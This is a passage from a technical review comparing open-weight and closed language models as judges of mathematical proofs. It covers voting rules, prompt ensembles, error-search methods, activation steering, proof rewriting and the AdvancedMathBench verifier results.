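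The controlled study is limited as evidence about proofs. Zhou and colleagues judged solutions by their final answers alone, and their verifiers could fall back on comparing answers, which isn't possible with a proof. Separating the causes on proofs would require collecting weak models' solutions to the same 80 olympiad problems and labeling them under the same rules.

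## Getting better verdicts from open-weight judges by repeated checking

On Hard2Verify, the weaker open-weight judges accepted nearly every step, and a majority vote over repeated readings did not help gpt-oss-20B. Without changing the model, a developer can still change what it looks for, how many times it reads a proof and how many objections it takes to fail one. With such changes, open-weight judges have performed nearly as well as closed ones on graded olympiad proofs. A pipeline of smaller open-weight models did less well on science questions, and many of its problems arose before any judge read the argument.

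### Open and closed judges on olympiad proofs

*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) tested four open-weight judges (gpt-oss-20B, gpt-oss-120B, Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3.5-122B) and two closed ones (GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro). Each judge read a problem and a model-written proof, with no reference solution or marking scheme, and gave one verdict on the whole proof.

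The proofs came from three sets with human grades. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) introduced IMO-GradingBench, which has 1,000 proofs for problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues, 2025) describes ProofBench, which has 429 proofs from recent competitions, and ProofArena, which has 204 from three 2025 competitions. Experts marked IMO-GradingBench and ProofBench from 0 to 7. Naik and colleagues counted only a 7 as correct and treated nearly perfect proofs as flawed.

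Averaged over the three sets and three prompts, balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro at low reasoning effort. Naik and colleagues call this gap of about ten points small, but the average of the two error rates is 23.4% for the open model, nearly twice the closed model's 12.3%.

They also asked each judge the same question three times and recorded how often all three verdicts matched. The open models trailed by up to 25 points on this measure of self-consistency. A consistent judge isn't necessarily a good one, because a judge that accepts every proof is perfectly consistent. Inconsistent verdicts are still useful to a developer, because when two conflict, one of them must be right.

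Most of the accuracy gap came from false acceptances. On average, the open models accepted flawed proofs 13.3 percentage points more often than the closed ones, while the two groups' rates of rejecting correct proofs differed by only 1.1 points.

The choice of prompt could affect verdicts more than the choice of model. One strict prompt, which makes the judge go through the proof step by step, cut the balanced accuracy of GPT-5.2 at high effort by 27.3 points. GPT-5.2 was already careful, and the prompt made it reject many correct proofs. Mahdavi and colleagues had tried the same prompt on a more lenient judge, the small open-weight Qwen3-30B-A3B, with a majority vote over five readings of each ProofArena proof, and it helped. Under a general prompt, Qwen3-30B-A3B accepted 99.9% of the correct proofs, but only 18.3% of the proofs it accepted were correct. Under the strict prompt, it accepted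 87.1% of the correct proofs, and 57.6% of the proofs it accepted were correct.

### Two ways of missing a mistake

Naik and colleagues read the explanations that judges gave when they passed flawed proofs, and found two recurring failures. In the first, the judge repeats the flawed argument as if restating it were the same as checking it. One proof combined inequalities in an invalid way, and gpt-oss-120B went through the same combination and approved it. (A simple mistake of this kind is to subtract one inequality from another. Although 5 > 4 and 3 > 1, 5 − 3 is less than 4 − 1.)

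In the second failure, the judge silently repairs the proof. Another proof had an incomplete case analysis, but gpt-oss-120B supplied the missing justification itself and passed the proof. Greater mathematical ability might not prevent this failure, since a stronger judge can fill more gaps.

To test whether gpt-oss-120B could detect such errors at all, the team took 200 proofs from IMO-GradingBench, 140 of them flawed. GPT-5 Mini, given the reference solution and marking scheme, described the error in each flawed proof. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, then repeatedly revised a set of judging prompts. The aim was for at least one prompt to lead gpt-oss-120B to the right error in each flawed proof. A rejection counted only if a further query found that the error gpt-oss-120B reported matched GPT-5 Mini's description.

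The search ended with twelve prompts that together caught 137 of the 140 errors. One has the judge look for a small counterexample to each lemma. Another, called Proof Repair, uses the second failure by having the judge try to repair the proof and reject it if it needs a specific change. The strictest prompt caught only 108 errors on its own, and one pair of prompts gave different verdicts on 51% of the problems.

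Naik and colleagues conclude that small models already have most of the ability they need and lack only the right prompts. The evidence is good for gpt-oss-120B, but the test is lenient. It counts an error as found if the model catches it with any of twelve prompts, and it ignores wrongly rejected correct proofs, even though some of the prompts led to rejection of up to 37.3% of them. The conclusion also doesn't hold equally for every small model, since Qwen3.5-35B caught only 90 of the 140 errors with the same prompts. The team checked only 15 of GPT-5 Mini's 140 error descriptions by hand.

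### Accepting a proof on eight votes of twelve

A second search, for balanced accuracy, produced an ensemble of twelve calls. Five use the same general grading prompt. The other seven use specialised prompts, such as one that checks the conditions of every theorem and one that compares what the proof establishes with what the problem asked. A proof passes if at least eight of the twelve calls accept it, so it can't pass if all five general calls reject it.

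On ProofBench, the ensemble raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2%, above both closed models, and its self-consistency from 76.8% to 92.0%. The team had tuned the prompts on gpt-oss-120B with proofs from IMO-GradingBench, so the gain carried over to another model and other proofs. On the full IMO-GradingBench, which includes the 200 tuning proofs, gpt-oss-120B with the ensemble accepted 14% of the flawed proofs and rejected 14% of the correct ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro at low effort also accepted 14% of the flawed proofs, but GPT-5.2 at high effort accepted 5%.

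These comparisons give the open models twelve calls per proof and the closed models one. They show that a developer can get close to a closed judge with an open one, but not how large the gap would be if both used an ensemble. The ensemble is also not always the best use of computation. On a sample of 400 proofs, a single call to gpt-oss-120B at high reasoning effort had higher balanced accuracy than the ensemble without high effort, and combining the two raised it further.

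The variety of the prompts was important. When the team merged all the instructions into one long prompt, it performed about as well as an ordinary prompt. Repeating the best single prompt twelve times, even with the best threshold chosen afterwards, was also less accurate and less self-consistent than the ensemble.

### Majority, threshold and unanimous voting

An example shows why the number of votes needed to pass matters so much. Suppose one reading catches the error in a flawed proof 40% of the time and wrongly rejects a valid proof 5% of the time. The judge reads each proof nine times, and for now the readings are independent. If each reading rejects a proof with probability $q$, the chance of at least $m$ rejections is

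$$P(\text{at least } m \text{ rejections}) = \sum_{j=m}^{9}\binom{9}{j}\,q^{\,j}(1-q)^{9-j}.$$

Setting $q = 0.4$ gives the share of flawed proofs the rule rejects, and setting $q = 0.05$ gives the share of valid proofs it wrongly rejects. The last column shows how many accepted proofs a person would have to read to find one valid proof, assuming that one in ten of all the proofs is valid. It uses a formula from Nie and colleagues, $1 + \frac{(1-p)(1-\text{TNR})}{p\cdot\text{TPR}}$, where $p$ is the share of valid proofs.

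| Rule for failing a proof | Flawed proofs caught (%) | Valid proofs accepted (%) | Accepted proofs per valid one |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single reading rejects | 40 | 95 | 6.7 |
| All nine reject | 0.03 | 100 | 10.0 |
| At least five reject (majority) | 27 | over 99.9 | 7.6 |
| At least three reject | 77 | 99 | 3.1 |
| At least two reject | 93 | 93 | 1.7 |
| Any one rejects (unanimity to pass) | 99 | 63 | 1.1 |

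The majority vote catches fewer errors than a single reading, because each reading is more likely to miss the error than to catch it. Requiring every reading to accept the proof catches nearly all errors but rejects more than a third of valid proofs. In this example, failing a proof on two or three rejections is a good compromise, because rejections are rare on valid proofs and common on flawed ones. The ensemble's rule is also stricter than a majority vote, since five rejections out of twelve are enough to fail a proof.

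*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) shows the same effect in a real judge, gpt-oss-120B, which decided whether coding agents had met individual written criteria. On the 80.2% of criteria where the judge was usually right, voting raised its accuracy towards 100%. On the other 19.8%, accuracy fell from 10.5% with one vote to 2.4% with seven and zero with nine. The zero was guaranteed because the experimenters used the same nine votes to sort the criteria, but the steady decline before it shows how voting can make a wrong verdict more likely.

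*Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* calls the unanimous rule "pessimistic verification". On a 300-proof sample from IMO-GradingBench, the rule's scores improved steadily as the number of readings grew, while those of majority voting hardly changed. In a variant called progressive pessimistic verification, the judge checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and stops as soon as it finds an error. With up to seven checks per proof, this variant raised the balanced F1 of GPT-5-mini, a closed-weight model, from 76.8 to 83.3 on the full set. The model caught 81.6% of the flawed proofs, up from about 66%, but accepted only 85.0% of the correct ones, down from 91.7%.

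The harm done by strictness depended on the model. The researchers read a sample of cases in which the progressive method had rejected a proof that the human graders had marked correct. Of GPT-5's 20 objections, nine pointed to serious errors that the graders had missed, nine pointed to minor ones, and only two were baseless. For the open-weight Qwen3-30B-A3B, 18 of 20 objections were baseless. A rule that fails a proof on any objection therefore suits a judge whose objections are usually sound, unlike those of this small open model.

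### Why repeated readings are not independent

The 99% in the example depends on every flawed proof having the same 40% chance of detection at each reading. In practice, a given model finds some errors easily and almost always misses others. Suppose the judge catches the error 75% of the time in half of the flawed proofs and 5% of the time in the other half. A single reading still catches 40% on average. Nine readings under the unanimous rule catch only 68%, because they find nearly all of the easy errors but only 37% of the hard ones. The majority rule catches 48%, compared with 27% when every error is equally hard to detect, because most readings spot the easy errors. If the judge always missed the hard errors, more readings would not catch them.

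False rejections also cluster on particular solutions. In a trial by Nie and colleagues, gpt-oss-120B checked each of 100 valid solutions to Putnam problems sixteen times. It rejected at least two of them every time. If each check had an independent 5% chance of rejecting a valid solution, this would essentially never happen.

Adding more readings also soon stopped helping. When the judge could reject at most 5% of valid solutions, gpt-oss-120B caught 41.4% of flawed solutions on one test set with 16 readings and 39.7% with 64. On another test set, it caught 35.6% with either number. If the readings had been independent and the proofs equally difficult, the share caught would have risen towards 100%.

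Using different models reduces the problem less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, assembled a panel of nine open and closed models from seven families. The models had to say whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority view of 100 people served as the answer key. For $k$ judges whose errors have an average correlation of $\bar\phi$, the panel is worth about

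$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\,\bar\phi}$$

independent votes. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 2.2 votes, and even an unlimited number with the same correlation would be worth only 2.6. The panel scored 72.0%, and its best member, the open-weight Qwen3-32B, scored 71.8%. The exact figure may not carry over to proofs. People often disagree about such sentences, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings that most of the 100 people didn't share.

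Mahdavi and colleagues similarly found that averaging several judges' scores to choose the best of eight proofs generally worked no better than using the best single judge. The success of Naik and colleagues' ensemble suggests that giving the judge different things to look for helps more, although they didn't measure how correlated the ensemble's votes were.

### Searching for errors and checking them separately

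OSVerify, a method from Nie and colleagues, divides a solution into smaller and smaller parts and has the model search each part for possible errors, with the full solution in view. A second call takes one suspected error at a time and judges whether it is real and serious enough to invalidate the solution. OSVerify repeats this check sixteen times for each suspected error and fails the solution if any one error is confirmed often enough.

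The idea is that checking a specific objection is easier than finding one. The search can also be aggressive, because the second call can discard baseless objections. The table gives the share of flawed solutions each method catches when it can reject at most 5% of valid ones. A zero means the method exceeded this limit, so the team scored it as if it had accepted every solution. FirstProof-Eval contains 94 solutions to research-level problems.

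| Model and method | Putnam100 | Hard2Verify | FirstProof-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B, one reading | 0 | 54.4 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-120B, any of 16 readings rejects | 0 | 1.8 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-120B, all 16 readings reject | 19.7 | 33.3 | 29.8 |
| gpt-oss-120B, best threshold on 16 readings | 38.4 | 69.2 | 35.9 |
| gpt-oss-120B, OSVerify | 70.4 | 84.7 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5-mini (closed), best threshold on 16 readings | 58.1 | 82.9 | 42.6 |
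| GPT-5-mini (closed), OSVerify | 82.9 | 85.7 | 60.0 |

The open model trailed GPT-5-mini on all three sets with voting alone. OSVerify brought it within about two points of GPT-5-mini on Hard2Verify and FirstProof-Eval, but not on Putnam100. When both methods used about 128,000 tokens per solution on Putnam100, OSVerify caught 86.2% of the flawed solutions and voting caught 41.4%, so the improvement wasn't simply due to more computation.

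Putnam100 is the weakest evidence of the three because its valid solutions are official ones and its flawed solutions come from language models, so a judge could tell them apart partly by style. Hard2Verify avoids this problem, but after the team's relabelling it has only 37 valid solutions, so the 5% limit allows only one false rejection.

The team also chose the thresholds in the table using the test solutions themselves. In a more realistic trial, they set the thresholds using 100 other valid Putnam solutions. Voting could then stay within the 5% limit only by accepting every solution, so it caught none of the 58 flawed test solutions. OSVerify caught 45 of them and rejected 2 of the 50 valid test solutions.

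### Changing strictness inside the model

Outside developers can access the internal activations of an open-weight judge, but not those of a closed one. In their study of verifier strictness, Zhou and colleagues used this access to correct the leniency of small judges. They collected a model's activations at the paragraph break just before it commented on a wrong step. They then subtracted the average for comments that accepted the step from the average for comments that rejected it, which gave a "stricter" vector. Adding this vector to the activations while the model writes shifts its verdicts. At the best setting for Qwen3-8B on the MATH part of ProcessBench, the stricter vector cut false acceptances by 33.3%, and a similar "more lenient" vector cut false rejections by 56.5%.

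Applying either vector to every solution reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other, so Zhou and colleagues added a small network that estimates from the activations whether a solution is correct. That estimate determines which vector to apply, if any. On Hard2Verify's first-error task, steering this way raised the balanced F1 of FARE-20B, a version of gpt-oss-20B fine-tuned as an evaluator, from 41.5 to 51.1. A majority vote over eight readings reached only 42.7. The vote raised the share of correct solutions that the judge accepted from 76.2% to 87.3%, but the share of errors it located stayed at about 28%. With steering, the judge located 37.3% of the errors, still a minority, and used about a sixth of the computation that the vote required.

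A judge that becomes stricter may not understand the mathematics any better. Mahdavi and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-30B-A3B to judge proofs. With one of their prompts, the share of accepted ProofArena proofs that were correct rose from 22.9% to 54.0%. But on problems with a known final answer, the share of accepted solutions with the right answer rose only from 60.4% to 62.6%, which was within the normal variation. They suggest that the model had learned to recognise a poor style of proof, such as one with missing justifications, more than to follow the mathematics.

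### Splitting a proof into modules

In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) rewrite the proof before judging it. A language model turns it into modules, each of which states its premises, its conclusion and the argument between them in ordinary mathematical language. The format is modeled on Lean's structure, but no formal proof checker verifies the logic. Instead, the judge checks one module at a time, taking the results of earlier modules as given. A final model call is used to decide which reported errors matter.

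One olympiad solution showed early on that a set cannot contain both $d$ and $-d$. A later lemma treated this as meaning that all the nonzero numbers in the set have the same sign, but $\{1, -2\}$ is a counterexample. The two statements were far apart in the original proof. The rewritten version stated the exact claim as a premise of the lemma, and the judge caught the mistake.

With the closed model GPT-5.4 mini and eight runs per proof, the method and direct judging both found around 90% of the wrong steps on Hard2Verify, but the method wrongly flagged 28% fewer correct steps. Its advantage was clearer on long arguments. On 100 mathematics papers with errors that their authors later corrected, it found more of the errors than direct judging, although both methods still missed roughly 40% after eight runs.

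Barkallah and colleagues tested only closed models, but Nie and colleagues ran the method with gpt-oss-120B on Hard2Verify. Under the 5% limit on false rejections, the method caught 89.6% of the flawed solutions, compared with 69.2% for votes on the unmodified solutions. Adding OSVerify's separate check of each suspected error raised the method's catch rate to 94.4%.

Rewriting the proof seems to matter more than checking it in small pieces. Mahdavi and colleagues found no improvement from judging the steps of a proof one by one, and Barkallah and colleagues got worse results when they graded the original steps separately. A module has to state what it relies on, which a step taken from the middle of a proof may not do. The rewriting model may silently fill a gap in the proof, as gpt-oss-120B did when judging, so that the judge never sees the gap. An optional loop reduces this risk by comparing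 the new version with the original.

### Certifying an answer or declining to

Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?*, ran a stricter kind of rewriting entirely on open-weight models. A solver answers a question, and a second model, the formalizer, rewrites the solution as a chain of typed steps. Each step must cite a known result, perform a computation or use something given in the problem. Each type of step has its own judges, another model call overrules pedantic objections, and the formalizer has a limited number of attempts to repair the chain. The pipeline then certifies the answer or declines to give one.

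The main test used 100 graduate-level science questions from GPQA, with three runs each. Qwen3-14B was the solver and the judge, and gpt-oss-20B was the formalizer. The solver's first answer was right 56.3% of the time. The pipeline certified 105 of the 300 attempts (35%), and 92 of these (87.6%) were correct. Certification raised accuracy by discarding most attempts. Accepting every first answer would have given 169 correct answers instead of 92, but also many more wrong ones.

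A simpler method did nearly as well as the pipeline. Gupta and colleagues sampled eight answers to each question from Qwen3-14B and kept an answer only if all eight agreed. This took about as many output tokens as one run of the pipeline, and far fewer input tokens. It also covered 35% of the questions, and 82.9% of the answers it kept were correct. That is 4.8 percentage points lower than the pipeline, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from −8.2 to 18.5, so the experiment doesn't show which method is better.

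This alternative isn't available for open-ended problems, however, because two correct proofs can be entirely different and so can't be matched like multiple-choice answers. Certification could therefore be more useful on proofs than on GPQA, but the experiment didn't test that.

Many of the pipeline's refusals came from technical errors or formalizer failures rather than poor reasoning, so it would be badly misleading to count every refusal as a judge's rejection. In a separate run of 100 questions with Qwen3-14B in every role, 12 ended in technical errors. In 52 of the 88 that finished, the formalizer never produced a valid chain for the judges to check, often because it put a fact's label where the answer should have been. In another comparison that changed only the formalizer, the share of certified answers was 14.5% with the original and 30.0% with gpt-oss-20B. On the AIME 2025 competition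 problems, 69 of 90 attempts ended in technical errors, mostly because a model got stuck in a loop.

A right answer didn't guarantee a sound chain either. A closed GPT-family model audited the 105 certified chains without seeing the answer key and accepted 71 (67.6%). Of the chains it rejected, 25 had correct answers. Some of these rejections may be mistaken, because the auditor saw a shortened version of each chain.

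Gupta and colleagues then measured how well different auditors agreed, using Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of chains on which two auditors agree and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance, given how often each accepts. The GPT-family auditor and a closed Claude-family model both judged 57 of the chains. They agreed on 46 (80.7%), where chance would give 54.8%, so kappa was 0.57. Two pairs of open-weight auditors scored 0.04 and −0.005.

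The figures are low partly because the open-weight auditors accepted roughly 89–94% of the chains. If two auditors each accept 92 of 100 chains and have only one rejection in common, they agree on 86 chains. Chance alone would give about 85, so kappa is only 0.05. With so few rejections, a few chains determine the result.

The conditions also favoured the closed pair. The closed auditors ran at very high reasoning effort, while the open-weight ones were limited to 4,096 output tokens, and gpt-oss-20B ran at low effort. Qwen3-14B, one of the open-weight auditors, had already served as the pipeline's judge, so it was auditing chains it had helped to approve. Kappa measures only agreement, and no person or proof checker established which chains were sound.

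## The AdvancedMathBench test on graduate-level proofs

Olympiad problems require ingenuity but little theory, so a judge that handles them well could still fail on topology or probability, where proofs depend on many definitions and theorems. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, July 2026) tests models on undergraduate and doctoral-exam mathematics. It has two parts, ProverBench, which measures how well models write proofs, and VerifierBench, which measures how well they judge them. The best open-weight judges did about as well as the best closed ones, but even these accepted more than a quarter of the flawed proofs.

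### Fatal and recoverable errors

The problems come from Chinese university exams, a student mathematics contest, textbooks, and doctoral qualifying exams at universities such as Stanford and Tsinghua. Several leading models wrote proofs, and an open-weight model, Intern-S2-Preview-35B, judged each proof several times. VerifierBench contains 888 of these proofs, chosen because they were plausible and that model's verdicts on them conflicted.

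Experts with doctoral-level training judged each proof and explained their judgement. ProcessBench's annotators stopped at the first error, but Kong and colleagues found that a model's proof often contains a small slip before the mistake that ruins it. Their experts therefore distinguished fatal errors, which break the whole argument, from recoverable errors, which are local and can be fixed with a minor correction. The experts marked the first fatal error and every recoverable error before it.

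One attempted proof in the benchmark is meant to show that the circle is the shortest smooth closed curve enclosing a given area. It shows that any shortest curve must have constant curvature and so be a circle, and concludes the result from this. The expert marked this conclusion as a fatal error because the proof never shows that a shortest curve exists. The same reasoning would prove that 1 is the largest positive whole number, because any larger $n$ is smaller than $n^2$ and so can't be the largest, which leaves only 1. The expert also marked a recoverable error in an earlier step, which mixes two sign conventions for curvature.

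A proof counts as correct only if it has neither kind of error. If the circle proof had contained only the sign slip, a judge that accepted it would still have made a false acceptance.

### Scoring the reason as well as the verdict

Each model reads the problem and the proof, without a reference solution, and returns an assessment and a list of errors. A model counts as rejecting the proof if it lists any substantive error.

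Kong and colleagues score these answers in two ways. The verdict score is the balanced F1 of the accept-or-reject decisions. The stricter score also takes the reasons into account, because a judge can reject a flawed proof by objecting to a step that is fine. For this, gpt-oss-120b compares the model's answer with the expert's notes and assigns one of four levels:

- An exact match accepts a correct proof, or finds every relevant error in a flawed one and makes no serious false accusation.
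- A basic match finds the first fatal error but misses a recoverable one or adds minor false accusations.
- A poor match rejects a flawed proof mostly for the wrong reasons.
- Wrong polarity means that the verdict itself is wrong.

On the circle proof, a judge that reported only the missing existence argument would get a basic match, and one that reported only the sign slip would get a poor match. The team later used these levels as training rewards, with values of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0. If the benchmark uses the same values, a stricter TNR of 55% doesn't mean the model found the right error in 55% of the flawed proofs, because partial matches also add to the score.

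gpt-oss-120b turned out to be one of the weakest judges on VerifierBench. Comparing an objection with an expert's explanation is much easier than finding the error, so this doesn't disqualify it as a scorer, but its mistakes do add noise to the stricter score.

### Open and closed models at the top

In the table, the TPR and the first TNR column refer to verdicts alone.

| Verifier | Weights | TPR | TNR | Verdict F1 | Stricter TNR | Stricter F1 |
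|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | open | 78.1 | 70.6 | 74.1 | 55.8 | 65.1 |
| GPT-5.5, extra-high effort | closed | 78.9 | 73.3 | 76.0 | 55.1 | 64.9 |
| GPT-5.5, high effort | closed | 78.4 | 73.8 | 76.0 | 53.6 | 63.6 |
| GLM-5.2 | open | 82.5 | 66.9 | 73.9 | 51.5 | 63.3 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | open | 80.8 | 63.1 | 70.9 | 50.3 | 62.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | open | 91.5 | 55.2 | 68.9 | 43.0 | 58.5 |
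| GPT-5.2 | closed | 66.9 | 65.0 | 65.9 | 50.8 | 57.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | closed | 94.0 | 49.0 | 64.4 | 39.1 | 55.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | closed | 96.4 | 37.9 | 54.4 | 35.0 | 51.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | open | 95.2 | 38.7 | 55.0 | 32.0 | 47.9 |
| Intern-S2-Preview-35B | open | 95.2 | 38.7 | 55.0 | 30.7 | 46.4 |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro has the highest stricter score, but its 0.2-point lead over GPT-5.5 is far too small to be meaningful. GPT-5.5's error counts imply that roughly 420 of the proofs are flawed, so the 0.7-point difference in stricter TNR amounts to about three proofs. On verdicts alone, GPT-5.5 is slightly ahead. The two models are best regarded as level, a large change from October 2025, when GPT-5 clearly led every open-weight model on Hard2Verify. Four open models also scored higher than GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 on both measures.

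When the models also had to give the right reason, their balanced F1 fell by an average of 9.0 points. GPT-5.5's TNR fell by 18.2 points and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's by 14.8, which is how DeepSeek caught up. One possible cause of GPT-5.5's larger drop is that it reports more errors, since wrongly reporting a serious error rules out an exact match even when the judge also finds the real one.

The best open-weight judge in the tests by Pandit and colleagues, gpt-oss-120b, scored 83.7 for whole solutions on Hard2Verify but only 55.0 on VerifierBench, where it rejected fewer than four in ten flawed proofs. The mathematics in VerifierBench is more advanced, but Hard2Verify also differed in asking for a verdict on every step and in not selecting solutions for being hard to judge.

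The three published verdict figures for gpt-oss-120b and Intern-S2 are identical, which could be a coincidence or a copying mistake. Their stricter TNRs differ slightly and are both very low, so gpt-oss-120b probably did perform poorly. GPT-5.5's error counts fit about 450 correct proofs, but Intern-S2's fit only about 350, so their rates may cover different sets of proofs.

### Similar scores from opposite faults

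GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have nearly the same verdict score, 65.9 and 64.4, but they make different mistakes. GPT-5.2 rejects a third of the correct proofs. Gemini rejects only 6% of them but accepts half of the flawed ones. At these rates, if each judged 100 proofs of which 10 were correct, GPT-5.2 would accept about 7 correct proofs and 32 flawed ones, and Gemini would accept about 9 correct and 46 flawed. An accepted proof would be about as likely to be correct with either model, but Gemini would accept more proofs in total and miss fewer of the correct ones.

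Kong and colleagues categorized the grading mistakes of GPT-5.5 at extra-high effort. The model rejected 95 correct proofs, 94 of them because it was too strict. It typically rejected these proofs for omitting a routine step that mathematicians leave out. In one case, it failed a proof because a stability argument used a standard linear approximation without deriving it.

The instructions may have encouraged such objections. They tell the judge to note any claim that is plausible but under-justified and to "judge conservatively". Listing a substantive gap also counts as a rejection, even if the judge thinks the proof is sound overall.

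Intern-S2 wrongly rejected only 17 proofs. In five of them, it misread a convention. For example, it rejected a proof for building the Borel sets (a standard family of sets in probability theory) from closed intervals instead of open ones, although the two constructions are equivalent. But it accepted 251 flawed proofs, compared with 112 for GPT-5.5.

| Error in the accepted proof | GPT-5.5 | Intern-S2 |
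|---|---|---|
| Unjustified logical leap | 51 | 100 |
| Calculation error | 15 | 32 |
| Missing case or derivation | 14 | 45 |
| Misreading of the problem | 11 | 33 |
| Wrong reference to an earlier step | 11 | 14 |
| Anything else | 10 | 27 |
| All false acceptances | 112 | 251 |

Unjustified leaps are the largest group for both models. GPT-5.5 thus accepts some leaps that the experts reject and rejects some omissions that the experts allow. Changing its threshold alone wouldn't make it match the experts, because it would also have to identify which omissions are routine in each branch of mathematics.

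### Writing proofs and checking them

ProverBench has 245 problems, 200 at undergraduate level and 45 at doctoral-exam level. GPT-5.5 at extra-high effort wrote acceptable proofs for 64.5% of the undergraduate problems and 48.9% of the doctoral ones. The rates were 54.0% and 40.0% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and 20.5% and 2.2% (one doctoral problem) for gpt-oss-120b. Hugging Face lists a different version of the *AdvancedMathBench* abstract, with 296 problems and scores of 75.8 and 66.1 for GPT-5.5, but the VerifierBench figures are the same in both versions.

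Kong and colleagues compared how well models write proofs with how well they judge them, using 31 problems that the two benchmarks share. Models that wrote better proofs also rejected more flawed ones, with a correlation of 0.78, but the correlation between writing and the overall judging score was only 0.21. This is probably because stronger writers detect more gaps but also reject more correct proofs, so a lower TPR offsets part of their gain in TNR.

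In individual models, the ability to write proofs is at best loosely related to the ability to judge them. Claude Opus 4.8 ranked second at writing undergraduate proofs, at 59.0%, but rejected only 37.9% of flawed ones. GLM-5.2 wrote acceptable proofs 44.5% of the time and rejected 66.9% of flawed ones. More reasoning effort raised GPT-5.5's undergraduate writing score from 53.3 to 64.5 but left its verdict score at 76.0.

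The correlations are uncertain. If they cover the eleven models in the main results, the 95% interval runs from about −0.45 to 0.72 for the 0.21 and from about 0.34 to 0.94 for the 0.78. The pattern differs on the full benchmarks, where undergraduate writing scores across the eleven models correlate at about 0.62 with TNR and 0.57 with the verdict F1. Without gpt-oss-120b and Intern-S2, which are both weak writers and lenient judges, these correlations fall to 0.16 and −0.03. So very weak writers seem to make poor judges of flawed proofs, but among better writers, writing skill barely predicts judging skill.

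Evidence from earlier work on other tasks is also mixed. The controlled study by Zhou and colleagues found a strong overall link between solving ability and judging ability, but its verifiers could compare final answers, which makes solving ability directly useful. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) tested 37 models on nine datasets and found that better solvers gained no more than others from checking their own answers. It suggests that strong reasoning models already check their work while solving, so a separate check adds little.

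### Training a verifier on expert labels

Kong and colleagues trained their own verifier from Intern-S2-Preview-35B to grade the proofs in ProverBench. They tested each stage on 94 VerifierBench proofs held out from training.

| Verifier | TPR | TNR | Verdict F1 | Stricter F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intern-S2 before training | 76.1 | 51.6 | 61.5 | 54.9 |
| Trained with a reward for the verdict only | 65.5 | 67.3 | 66.4 | 59.5 |
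| Trained with a reward for the reason too | 66.1 | 72.1 | 69.0 | 62.6 |
| With more expert labels | 56.8 | 79.8 | 66.4 | 60.5 |
| With repaired proofs | 81.4 | 77.0 | 79.1 | 72.2 |
| With eight readings that must all accept | 79.4 | 85.0 | 82.1 | 73.9 |
| GPT-5.5, extra-high effort | 63.2 | 80.0 | 70.6 | 61.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 65.0 | 75.8 | 69.9 | 63.0 |

The team trained the verifier with GRPO, at first rewarding only the right verdict. This made the verifier stricter, so it caught more flawed proofs but also rejected more correct ones. In a separate run from the same starting model, they used the four-level reward instead, and both rates were slightly higher.

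That result is more interesting than its size suggests, because the four-level reward favours acceptance in doubtful cases. If a proof is correct with probability $c$, accepting it earns an expected reward of $c$. Rejecting it earns $(1-c)\,r$, where $r$ is the average reward for the reasons given when a rejection is right. Accepting therefore pays whenever

$$c > \frac{r}{1+r}.$$

With a verdict-only reward, $r$ is 1, and the verifier earns more by accepting a proof when it thinks the chance that the proof is correct is above 50%. If the reasons earn 0.5 on average, that threshold drops to 33%, so the verifier would earn more by accepting some proofs that it thinks are probably wrong. In the experiment, the share of flawed proofs it rejected (TNR) rose anyway, which suggests that learning to give the right reason also improved its judgement. The evidence is thin, since the gain is about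 three proofs.

The team then had additional models write proofs for the ProverBench problems, again picked those on which a verifier was uncertain, and had experts annotate them, for a total of about 2,000 labelled examples. Most of the selected proofs were flawed, so training on them made the verifier reject proofs too readily, and its TPR fell to 56.8.

The largest gain came from correcting this imbalance. The original models revised their flawed proofs using the experts' suggestions, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.5 checked the results. About 1,200 repaired proofs passed and were added to the training set as correct examples. TPR rose by 24.6 points, while TNR fell by 2.8. No expert had to label the repaired proofs, but some may contain errors that both checking models missed, and the verifier would have learned to accept those errors.

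The final stage applied the unanimous rule from *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* to eight readings of each proof, which added 3.0 points. TPR fell by only two points, but would have fallen to 19% if the readings had been independent, so the verifier gives nearly the same verdict on a proof every time. The trained verifier scored 79.1 without this rule, so its advantage over GPT-5.5 doesn't depend on it.

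### Selecting proofs that one model found hard

Kong and colleagues measured Intern-S2's uncertainty about a proof by the entropy of its repeated verdicts,

$$H(p) = -p\log p - (1-p)\log(1-p),$$

where $p$ is the share of readings that accept the proof. Entropy is highest when half of the readings accept and zero when they all agree. Selecting for high entropy saves experts from reading proofs that are easy to judge, but it also means that VerifierBench isn't a random sample of model-written proofs. A judge's TPR and TNR there don't estimate how it would do on all the proofs that a model writes during training.

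Selection also affects the comparison between judges. It removes the proofs that Intern-S2 confidently and correctly judged, which probably lowers its score relative to very different models. It also removes the flawed proofs that Intern-S2 accepted every time. These errors are the most dangerous for anyone using such a model as a reward, because repeated readings would not catch them.

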